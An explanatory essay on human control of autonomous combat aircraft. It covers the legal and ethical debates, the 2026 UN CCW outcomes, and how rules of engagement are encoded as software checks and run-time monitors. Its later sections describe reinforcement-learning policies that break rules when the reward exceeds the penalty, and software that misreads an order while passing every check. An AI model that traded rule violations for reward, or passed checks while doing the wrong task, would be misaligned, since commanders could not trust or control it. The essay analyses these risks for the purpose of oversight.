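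Tracing is difficult here because the relevant knowledge is spread across several people. The engineers know how the software keeps a track attached to the right aircraft, but they know nothing about this mission. The pilot knows the mission but may not know that an approval never lapses. The air commander expected jamming but may know little about the tracking software or how long approvals last. Training could give the pilot enough of this knowledge to meet the tracing condition, but a pilot who has not learned how long an approval lasts does not meet it just by pressing the button.

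How long ago permission was given therefore matters less than what can change in the meantime without the aircraft detecting it. A ten-minute delay matters more when the target is a fighter than when it is a bunker. The definition's weakness is that it does not specify how many reasons a system must respond to, or how reliably. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered a theory from which engineers could derive such requirements, so they can fairly say that they never meant it to supply numbers. Until somebody derives the requirements, every air force can conclude that its own aircraft meets the definition.

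### A ban, or a list of limits

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that bans weapons people cannot use with meaningful human control and regulates the rest. Its best argument comes from the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The law assigns that judgment to people, and it concerns a particular place and time, so commanders cannot make it if they cannot foresee where or when a weapon will strike. The coalition's *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the UN talks in March, adds that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users need a "functional understanding" of the system.

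Outsiders cannot see how much control a person has over an aircraft, which is a serious problem for a ban. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can let an aircraft that used to wait for approval pick its own targets. States that obeyed the ban would then be at a disadvantage against states that cheated. Supporters can point to the existing ban on blinding laser weapons, which has no inspection system but still shapes what governments buy and what their lawyers approve. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because armies could do without blinding lasers fairly easily, whereas air forces want aircraft that keep fighting when an enemy jams them.

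The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies less on the general phrase "meaningful human control" than on specific rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. To explain this limit, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to ordinary service before the strike. A tank does not change status in that way, so the risk of hitting a protected object is lower.

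Air combat is a comparatively easy case for these rules. An enemy fighter is a military objective by nature, while an airliner carrying troops is one only because of its use, so the rules would not let a CCA select the airliner by itself. The proposed ban on targeting people would probably not cover attacks on the fighter, because the software looks for aircraft, not people.

The ICRC's main concern is the risk of unlawful killing. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Aircrew seldom surrender in flight, and software that searches for aircraft is unlikely to attack somebody who has bailed out. Distinguishing between weapons that target people and weapons that target aircraft is therefore a reasonable way to reduce mistakes, even though an attack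 on a fighter also kills its pilot. The distinction gives no reason to think that killing a pilot matters less than killing an infantry soldier.

### Judgment before the attack, control during it

American officials defended their preference for "judgment" in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. They argued that a machine should carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that more manual control does not always help. For example, a guided bomb that nobody can steer after release usually lands closer to its target than an unguided one that a pilot aims by eye.

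In September 2025, Pakistan's delegation distinguished human judgment from human control, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21. In Pakistan's account, judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on that judgment, for example by stopping an attack under way or changing its target. The pilot in the ten-minute case exercised judgment at 15:10 and lost the power to stop the attack when the enemy jammed the link. If only judgment is required, the attack is acceptable, even though the pilot can no longer correct that judgment if circumstances change.

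A defender of the American view can answer that this is true of most weapons. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, so the judgment has to come before firing. The comparison works for a weapon that soon arrives at a place somebody chose, but less well for an aircraft that can follow a target for ten minutes and choose when to fire.

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, thinks that both sides focus too much on the moment of firing. Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes the steps that lead to a conventional air strike. Analysts study the target, planners choose the weapon and estimate the civilian damage, lawyers advise and a commander approves. The pilot may then release a satellite-guided bomb at coordinates that other people chose, without seeing the target. Ekelhof concludes that militaries already distribute control among many people,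 and that a standard focused on the person who fires misdescribes how they work.

Ekelhof's account is convincing as a description, and it fits the invented mission, in which ministers, planners, a commander and a pilot each decided something. The danger is that when so many people share control, nobody has enough of it to prevent a mistake. The account can meet this objection if forces state who must check what, and when. Even then, a crewed bomber's pilot can break off the attack after noticing something odd, while nobody can do so for a CCA whose link the enemy has jammed. The checks at earlier stages have to make up for that.

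### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger and need not protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain. The argument fits uncrewed aircraft, because a commander could send a CCA close to an unidentified aircraft to look at it, at a risk that might be unacceptable for a crewed fighter.

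Nothing ensures that governments will use the aircraft this way. They may write ROE that let a CCA shoot to save itself, or they may use force more often because they no longer risk a pilot. Arkin's claim also depends on software that works against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Supporters can fairly respond that human crews make terrible mistakes too, and that people and machines should be compared in the same conditions.

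Even if the comparison favoured the machine, that would not justify letting it fire without approval, because the sensors and software that recognise a civilian aircraft can also warn the pilot. Relying on the machine's identification conflicts with requiring the pilot's approval only when the pilot cannot answer in time. The CCA can then hold its fire, which spares anyone it has wrongly targeted but may let a real attacker through to bomb a city. Arkin's argument is strongest in that case, and weakest when a CCA is hunting enemy fighters that pose no immediate threat to anyone.

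### The accountability gap

Suppose the software attaches the track to the wrong aircraft during those ten minutes, and the CCA shoots down an airliner. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for the deaths. The programmers did not choose the target and may have warned that the system could err. The commander could not predict or control what it would do. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for every killing, so on his view using such a weapon is always wrong.

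Sparrow's argument does not affect state, criminal and moral responsibility equally. A state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces whether or not a particular officer is guilty. Criminal guilt is harder to establish, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. This is already true today, and human crews who kill civilians through an honest mistake seldom go to prison. A commander can also be morally responsible for an earlier choice. One who sends a CCA knowing that it cannot recheck its target after losing the link has accepted that risk.

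This reply shows that there can often be a responsible person, provided the force decides in advance who it is. But investigators would still need stored records, of the kind the Senate committee's draft would require, to prove what that person knew. Without those records, the gap exists in practice even if the philosophical argument for it fails.

### The dignity argument

In 2013 the lawyer Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, put a different objection to the Human Rights Council. He argued that a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, and that letting it decide who dies treats people as objects. In his view, this would be wrong even if the machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers and someone was always held responsible for the result.

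Critics respond that shells and landmines show no respect for their victims either. It is not obvious that a soldier suffers a greater indignity when software launches the missile than when a bored officer does. Defenders of the argument say the wrong is that no human being considered killing this person. With a shell, somebody at least decided to attack these soldiers in this place. Many people object to landmines partly because nobody makes that decision.

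By this reasoning, the ten-minute-old permission is acceptable because the pilot decided to attack that fighter and whoever was flying it, but an order to attack any fighter in the box is not. The argument is weaker for air combat than for infantry fighting, because pilots who shoot beyond visual range already aim at a symbol and think about an aircraft rather than its crew. Either dignity requires less attention to the individual than Heyns suggested, or much of modern air combat violates it.

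### The text that experts adopted in September 2026

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they add protocols on particular weapons. Informal meetings began in 2014, and the parties set up a standing expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

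In 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. A draft from that December called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could include control exercised beforehand.

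The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that whether a system fits this characterisation depends on its capability, not its purpose or main function. The chair said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers determined, such as a particular formation. If people name only a category and the system chooses within it, the system still fits the characterisation.

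The chair's distinction is almost the same as the one in the American directive. This is awkward for treaty supporters, because a CCA limited to a track or formation that its pilot selected would apparently fall outside the chair's text, no matter how long ago the pilot gave permission. But the text also emphasizes capability, and many CCAs may be able to choose targets within a category if somebody changes their settings. An aircraft that is semi-autonomous under the directive could therefore count as an autonomous weapon under the chair's text.

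It is also unclear which components count as part of the weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with a weapon, while the adopted wording covers components "operating together". A ground radar that passes data to a CCA could therefore count as part of the weapon and need its own legal review. Sari doubts that states clearly intended this.

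Paragraph 36 of the draft that the group considered in its last week dealt with human control. It covered oversight by a responsible chain of command and limits on the type of target, duration, area and number of engagements. Only a human was to change the target or the mission parameters, and people had to be able to deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, urged states to keep all of these provisions.

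States did not keep all of it. Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the chair's June draft and found that they had removed:

- the limit on the number of engagements
- the rule that a weapon's target or mission parameters may not substantially change without human action or approval
- the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability
- the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires

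The loss of traceability directly affects the accountability gap. One definition of the term offered to the group was recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour, all of which investigators of the airliner case would need. Russia, India and Israel had complained that terms such as traceability were unclear.

States also disagreed about the ban on unpredictable effects. The United States called it redundant, because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria agreed that it only restated the law and could not see why anybody objected. But Israel said the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm, based on the information available before an attack, and does not require people to foresee the effects of the weapon itself. If Israel is right, a commander may send a CCA whose behaviour after ten minutes of jamming is partly unknown,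 as long as the assessment beforehand was reasonable. States evidently do not agree on what existing law requires, which weakens the claim that existing law is enough.

States also disagreed over word order. Portugal and Pakistan wanted "human judgement and control", while the United States and others preferred "control and human judgement". The order matters because control without the word "human" could be control by a machine, such as an automatic cut-off that blocks a launch outside the patrol box. Türkiye's statement on the last day refers to "control and human judgment" throughout the text. Türkiye also put on record that the text does not require constant direct human control in every phase, and that a weapon may act by itself within parameters a person authorised earlier. That reading would allow the ten-minute-old permission and probably the four-hour order.

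In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

### What the November conference decided

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with this text. They adopted something weaker than either of the two proposals for treaty negotiations under consideration, which Løvold described in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) and *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

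| Mandate | Timetable | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Proposal by Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| Decision of 21 November | Expert group meets in 2027 and 2028 | An instrument, with its legal status undecided |

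The official decision gives the expert group two years "to elaborate by consensus" an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and that states will choose only when the drafting ends. The attempt to start treaty negotiations failed, but headlines such as Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) overstate the failure. The group must now write an instrument, whereas its previous task was to collect elements for one. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

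The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections in the final all-night session.

China's position is less clear. In a 2022 working paper, it supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. A weapon would have to be, among other things, impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what people expect. A CCA with a working recall command would therefore fall outside the ban. JURIST names the United States and Russia among the opponents of a treaty mandate and does not mention China.

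In October, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Under the convention's consensus rule, however, any of its 128 parties can block the text in 2028 or insist that it be voluntary. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries building the most advanced aircraft might stay out.

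### What argument cannot settle

A person's approval is not enough if they do not understand what they are approving, and a recent approval can be worse than an old one. Better technology might answer some objections, but not the dignity argument. Reasoning alone can establish these points, but most of the positions also rest on factual claims about aircraft and the people who supervise them.

The tracking condition depends on whether engineers can turn the reasons behind ROE into checks that software makes in flight, and on how well those checks work when an enemy uses jamming and deception. The tracing condition depends on whether pilots understand what their aircraft will do after the link fails. The case for human approval depends on people noticing when the software is wrong, despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Ekelhof's view holds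 only if planners catch errors that the pilot no longer can. Testing Arkin's prediction requires a fair comparison with human crews, who have shot down their own side's aircraft.

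## How a rule becomes a limit in the software

The tracking condition requires an aircraft to respond to the reasons behind its orders. Software can respond only to what it can compute, so somebody has to rewrite each order as a test on data the aircraft has. This rewriting preserves almost all of some orders but loses the most important part of others.

### From a sentence to a test

To turn an order such as "do not enter neutral airspace" into a test that software can run, an engineer needs to specify a quantity the aircraft can measure, a limit to compare it with, when to compare them, and what to do if the test fails. For this order, the quantity is the aircraft's estimated position and the limit is a line of coordinates along the border. The software compares them several times a second and turns the aircraft away if it gets too close.

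Four of the limits in the invented mission over the strait convert in this way:

| Rule | What the software compares | What could make the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the patrol box | Estimated position with stored coordinates | False satellite signals, or a mistyped coordinate |
| Attack only from 14:00 to 18:00 | Onboard clock with two stored times | A clock set to the wrong time zone |
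| Fire at most two missiles | Number of launches so far with the number two | A failed launch that the software does not count correctly |
| Fire only at a target the pilot approved | Track number in the approval with the target's track number | A track that has jumped to another aircraft |

These rules are easy to encode because each has a yes-or-no answer that competent engineers would compute in much the same way. But the ROE still leave some choices to the engineers. A missile launched at 17:59 hits its target after 18:00, so somebody must decide whether the time limit applies to the launch or the impact. The patrol box could apply to the aircraft, its target or the missile's whole path. A human pilot who noticed the ambiguity could ask about it, but the aircraft will follow whichever reading an engineer chose, and the commander may never learn that there was a choice.

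### Rules that need judgment

Rules about hostile intent, necessity and proportionality are much harder to encode because they don't specify how to reach the judgments they require. A program can combine signs such as closing speed and radar use into a score for hostile intent, but a fighter that is only testing a patrol may score as high as a real attacker. Necessity depends on whether an alternative, such as a warning, would work, so the program would have to predict how another pilot would respond. Proportionality requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, which have no common unit.

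Such a rule still requires judgment after it is put into a file that a computer can read. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten ROE for a language model that coordinates military devices at a checkpoint. One of them forbids lethal force unless hostile intent is "confirmed by sensor evidence". No sensor measures intent, so the language model has to decide what counts as confirmation. Another language model checks its decisions, but it could easily misread the same ambiguous cases. A more useful rule on the list is to fall back on defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous, but this works only if the model recognises the ambiguity.

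An engineer can write a rule that specifies who must make the judgment, so that the software doesn't have to make it. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes machine-readable rule files for AI agents. Its example for a military mission-planning assistant prohibits autonomous use of force and refers every target designation to a human. Software can check both rules easily, but the aircraft needs a working link or an approval received before the link failed.

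Planners can also replace a rule that needs judgment with a cruder one that doesn't. If they cannot encode proportionality, they can forbid all attacks over towns or near civilian air routes. This rules out some lawful attacks, but commanders can predict what the aircraft will do. NATO's existing safe-distance charts and lists of sensitive sites supply some of the data for such rules.

### Arkin's ethical governor

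Ronald Arkin designed a mechanism meant to make armed machines obey the law of war. In the late 2000s, his group at Georgia Tech built a prototype for a simulated uncrewed aircraft and called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the program that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out.

The governor works in four steps:

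1. It turns sensor and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the ROE. If one applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an active rule that requires the attack. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the least harmful option that would still destroy the target. If even that option would do too much damage, it blocks the attack.

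In one demonstration, the simulated aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the buildings and selected one that might still kill the people in the taxi.

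The taxi example shows how the designers handled proportionality. They graded the target's military importance from 1 to 5 and the civilian damage as none, low, medium or high, and a table set which combinations were acceptable. At level 2, for example, low damage was permissible and medium damage was not. They invented the values for the demonstration. An air force would need real ones, and whoever filled in the table would be making the proportionality judgment months ahead, without knowing about the taxi. Deciding in advance has an advantage, because lawyers and commanders can debate a table for weeks, while a pilot may have 20 seconds. But the law requires a judgment about each attack, and five grades of importance leave out most of what makes one attack different from another.

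Blocking an attack unless several tests succeed is a sensible default, but the demonstrations could not show whether the governor would work with real sensors. The simulation supplied the cemetery's location, and the design depended on the aircraft identifying targets accurately. A funeral in an unmarked field would not have triggered the prohibition on attacking cultural sites. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that it was impossible to know whether the US Defense Department meant to use the design.

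### How often a "hostile" label is right

Arkin's governor assigns each identification a degree of certainty and compares that certainty with a threshold that people set before the mission. Choosing the threshold is difficult because a sensor's accuracy alone does not determine how often people should trust it.

Suppose 2% of the aircraft tracks in an area are hostile. A sensor correctly labels 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly labels 2% of the others as hostile. Out of 10,000 tracks, it correctly labels 190 of the 200 hostile ones and wrongly labels 196 of the other 9,800 as hostile. So 190 of its 386 "hostile" labels are correct, or about 49%.

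The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then:

probability that a "hostile" label is right = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The result depends heavily on *p*. If half the tracks were hostile, the same sensor's "hostile" labels would be correct about 98% of the time. A threshold that worked well in an exercise full of enemy aircraft could therefore fail badly in airspace full of airliners. With 2% of tracks hostile, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for 95% of those labels to be correct.

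The usual remedy is to add a second sensor and require that both agree. In the table, the second sensor is assumed to be as good as the first, and only how much their errors overlap varies.

| Second sensor | Correct "hostile" labels | False "hostile" labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 196 | 49% |
| Errors independent of the first sensor's | about 181 | about 4 | 98% |
| Repeats a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms | about 181 | about 20 | 90% |
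| Repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms | about 181 | 98 | 65% |
| Repeats every label of the first sensor, right or wrong | 190 | 196 | 49% |

Nearly all the benefit of requiring agreement comes from independence. But requiring agreement also roughly doubles the number of hostile aircraft that are not labelled hostile, from 10 to about 20.

In the mission over the strait, the software used two means of identification, the aircraft's origin and its radar emissions, and merged them into one track. If it attached both to the wrong aircraft, they would agree but both would be wrong. A rule that requires only a certain number of means of identification would not prevent this error. A better rule would also require that no single fault or deception could produce both.

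### Run-time assurance

Air forces already use run-time assurance to stop aircraft hitting the ground. It is similar to a governor for weapons, which has not been used outside the laboratory. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a monitor checks the aircraft and the commands it is receiving, and a simple backup controller takes over when those commands would break a safety limit.

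The main controller can be a person, an ordinary program or a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the monitor doesn't depend on how the controller works. Engineers can focus their checks on the monitor and backup, which are much smaller, and don't have to repeat those checks every time they update the main program. This is useful for a CCA, whose software may change often.

The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in the 2010s. It uses no machine learning. According to an article on the Air Force Reserve Command website, it acts the instant the predicted flight path touches the stored terrain profile. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten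 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

The prediction matters because an aircraft can be within a limit and already be certain to break it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. They therefore distinguish the states that a rule allows from the smaller set of states from which the vehicle can keep obeying the rule.

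The same applies to a border. An aircraft in a level turn at speed *v*, pulling *n* times the force of gravity, follows a circle of radius *v*² / (*g*√(*n*² − 1)), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 900 kilometres an hour and five times gravity, the radius is about 1.3 kilometres. A CCA flying straight at the neutral border must start turning at least that far away to avoid crossing it, so its software must check the distance to the border, not only whether the aircraft has crossed it.

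Companies are now building such monitors into mission autonomy software. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design I* (Lieber Institute, 2026), an article on American combat aircraft, reports that Shield AI's Hivemind program uses several independent monitors to keep the aircraft within set limits, following a published industry standard. According to the article, this helps legal reviewers, who need predictable behaviour. The article is good evidence of what the company says it has built, but not of how well the monitors would work if an enemy fed them false data.

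Applying the method to weapons as well as flight raises several problems. Auto GCAS has a backup that is nearly always safe, because climbing away from the ground rarely harms anybody. The equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire, which is easy to program but not always the safer choice. After a missile is launched, the monitor can do nothing unless the missile still accepts commands. The monitor also has no instrument for detecting hostile intent that is comparable to those it uses to check height against terrain.

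The designers' priorities would also have to change. Hobbs and Li report that Auto GCAS ranked its priorities as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The system waits until after a pilot would have pulled up, because pilots might switch it off if they found it a nuisance. A monitor that enforces an ROE prohibition has to interfere whenever the mission conflicts with it. Commanders who lose shots because of false alarms may want a switch to disable the monitor, and that switch would need as much protection as the rule itself.

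### Learned behaviour and tolerated violations

Some mission autonomy software learns its behaviour through reinforcement learning. The program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and gradually adopts the actions that score higher. The simplest way to add a rule is to subtract points for breaking it. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026), for example, the simulated aircraft loses points if it leaves the mission airspace.

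When a rule is written as a penalty, the program will learn to break it whenever the expected gain is larger than the penalty. Suppose the program earns 50 points for destroying the target and loses 10 for crossing the border. It will then learn to cross whenever doing so raises its chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. Whoever chose those values made it worthwhile to violate neutral airspace in such cases, even though nobody instructed the program to do so.

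Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the rule separate from the score. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the standard definition. The program looks for a policy π, meaning a way of choosing actions, that solves:

maximise *J*<sub>R</sub>(π) subject to *J*<sub>C</sub>(π) ≤ *d*

Here *J*<sub>R</sub> is the expected total reward, *J*<sub>C</sub> is the expected total cost, and *d* is the highest value of *J*<sub>C</sub> the designers will accept. If each violation counts as a cost of one, *d* is the highest average number of violations allowed per sortie.

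This limit is still weaker than a prohibition. An order not to enter neutral airspace allows no violations, but with *d* = 0.01 the aircraft may average one in 100 sorties. If each sortie carries an independent 1% chance of a violation, a force that flies 100 sorties has a 63% chance of at least one. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that expected-cost limits suit matters such as battery use, where occasional excess is tolerable, but that for catastrophic failures the limit should be zero.

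A plan can also meet a limit on average while breaking the rule too often in one situation. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally common situations and a 5% limit. A plan never breaks the rule in situation A but breaks it 10% of the time in situation B. The average is 5%, so the plan is acceptable under the standard formula, although it breaks the rule twice as often as intended whenever B occurs. If the limit must hold in each situation, the program has to stand down in B. For a CCA, situation A might be open sea and situation B a crowded air route beside a neutral border. The study's planning programs learned from wargame missions, and one of them stayed within its limit on average but exceeded it almost fourfold in one scenario.

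A program required to commit no violations may still commit some. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method reaches the minimum possible cost in a finite model, but for the practical version they prove only step-by-step improvement under certain conditions. Showing through testing that violations are rare takes many trials. Bagci and colleagues point out that it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%. By the same calculation, a limit of 1% needs 299 clean trials and a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995. A program can also avoid all violations by always standing down, so a perfect record doesn't show whether an acceptable plan existed.

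It makes more sense to let learned software propose an action and have ordinary code check it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes checkers that block a forbidden action, such as one without the required authorization, just before a program executes it. It also describes "behavioral contracts", which an AI agent satisfies if its probability of compliance meets a stated minimum. Such a contract may be good enough for fuel use or formation flying. But the rule that a weapon release needs a valid approval is simple enough to enforce every time, so there is no reason to accept a probability of compliance.

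### Turning an operator's intent into tasks

An operator's order contains far fewer details than the aircraft needs. Suppose the fighter pilot orders a CCA to "keep those fighters away from the tanker", a friendly refuelling aircraft. The software must work out which tracks are "those fighters", choose between staying near the tanker and flying out to meet them, set a course, decide whether to switch on the radar, and recognise when the job is finished.

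Mako describes Anduril's Lattice as software of this kind, which breaks an operator's high-level intent into separate tasks for a team of aircraft. Mako's second article, *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026), reports that in February 2026 an operator on the ground sent a YFQ-42A high-level commands, which Collins Aerospace's Sidekick program interpreted and carried out. The US Air Force's common architecture lets different companies' programs run on different aircraft. It ensures that two programs can receive the same command, but they might interpret it differently.

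The tanker order could go wrong in several ways. The pilot may have meant two fighters to the west, while the software includes a third aircraft that has just joined them. The software may measure success by the distance between the fighters and the tanker. Flying straight at the fighters with the radar on would then be a good solution by that measure, but it would look like an attack to their pilots. The pilot giving the order may also have assumed that the CCA would stay out of range of missiles on the coast, and so never mentioned it.

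Limits set in advance catch only some of these mistakes. They will stop the CCA from crossing the border or firing without approval. But if it misreads a task, stays within its permitted area and hours, and launches no weapon, it will pass every check while doing something the pilot did not want.

Pilots guard against misheard instructions by reading them back to air traffic controllers. To be useful, a read-back from software must state how the software has interpreted the pilot's order, because repeating the pilot's words would show only that the message had arrived. For example, it might list tracks 14 and 15, a position 20 kilometres west of the tanker, radar on, no weapons prepared, and a finish time of 16:00. The pilot can then notice that track 15 is the wrong aircraft or that the radar should be off.

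Reading back an order takes time and attention from a pilot who is also flying a fighter. It cannot reveal that track 14 has a false label, because the pilot and the software rely on the same merged data. It also cannot list everything the aircraft might do later. It is probably worth requiring for any order that changes the targets, the area or the state of the weapons, but a nuisance for an ordinary change of course.

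An operator's order can also conflict with the ROE. Under the checkpoint rules discussed earlier, operator instructions cannot override ROE. This is the right default because the pilot may not know about a restriction that ministers consider vital. But sometimes the pilot is right and the stored rules are out of date, for example because the air commander has just activated a rule by radio. The aircraft then needs a secure way to receive the change. Arkin's design allowed for this by storing mission rules separately from the law of war, and required two authorised people to alter the legal rules.

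### Executable legal rules

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes that organisations register their AI systems and bind each one to legal documents that a computer can apply. This would tie legal orders to software much more closely. In the military version, a planner writes the mission plan in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with rules in code. Each coded rule states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and what notice it requires. The commander then gives approval with a digital signature.

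Before the aircraft acts, a component called a legal interlock compares the proposed act with the coded rules. It can allow the act, block it, or refer it to a named officer. The rules are stored on dedicated hardware aboard the aircraft, so they still apply when the link fails. The aircraft may act only within the plan's limits on area, time and target type.

The best part of the scheme is that it pairs each paragraph with its coded version. A military lawyer who cannot read a whole program could still compare one sentence with one rule, and settle questions such as whether 18:00 is the time of launch or of impact. The system would also record which officer approved an action, under which version of the orders and on what data, which would help to close the accountability gap.

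The interlock applies a judgment that the commander made earlier, and only the part of it that fitted into a coded condition. Blycha and colleagues, who would encode ROE and the commander's intent as well as the mission plan, claim more for it, writing that "the commander's judgment is applied to each engagement". If the act needs referring to an officer, the aircraft needs a link. A cancellation sent during jamming takes effect only once the link returns.

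The proposal's worked example also leaves out the difficult cases. It concerns a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, whose onboard rules govern manoeuvres. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and lists testing among the open questions. For now, it is a promising way to write, sign and record limits, but only those that were already fairly easy to encode.

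### "Meaningful human command"

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer to build on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They draw on Australian military doctrine, which treats command as a matter of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, and control as authority over part of what subordinates do.

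This is a fair description of how pilots are supposed to use CCAs, since they aren't meant to choose the aircraft's every turn. It also draws attention to how good the order is before the link fails, which matters more in contested airspace than the ability to steer.

The comparison with a subordinate is weak because mission command works only when a junior officer understands why an order exists and can see when following it no longer serves that purpose. An officer whom the minister has told to keep a neighbour out of the war will hesitate to chase a fighter over the border, even if the written order doesn't mention borders. Software will hold back only if somebody has encoded the border or trained it to recognise the problem, which is the difficulty the proposal was meant to avoid. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They ask whether machines can meet the principles of mission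 command, and for several they answer "Yes and No".

Mission command also relies on accountability. A commander can trust subordinates partly because they answer for what they do, but a CCA cannot be held accountable. Unless a force states exactly which human answers for each delegated decision, "command" could come to mean little more than giving the aircraft a vague order and hoping it acts as intended.

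### What a proof covers

Engineers can sometimes do better than testing by using formal verification. They write the program and its requirement in mathematical form, and a tool either proves that the program can never break the requirement or finds a case where it does. For a CCA, they might prove that the computer never sends a launch command unless the target matches a stored approval, the estimated position is inside the box, the clock is within the permitted hours and the aircraft has launched fewer than two missiles. Such a proof covers every sequence of events in the mathematical model, including those no tester thought of.

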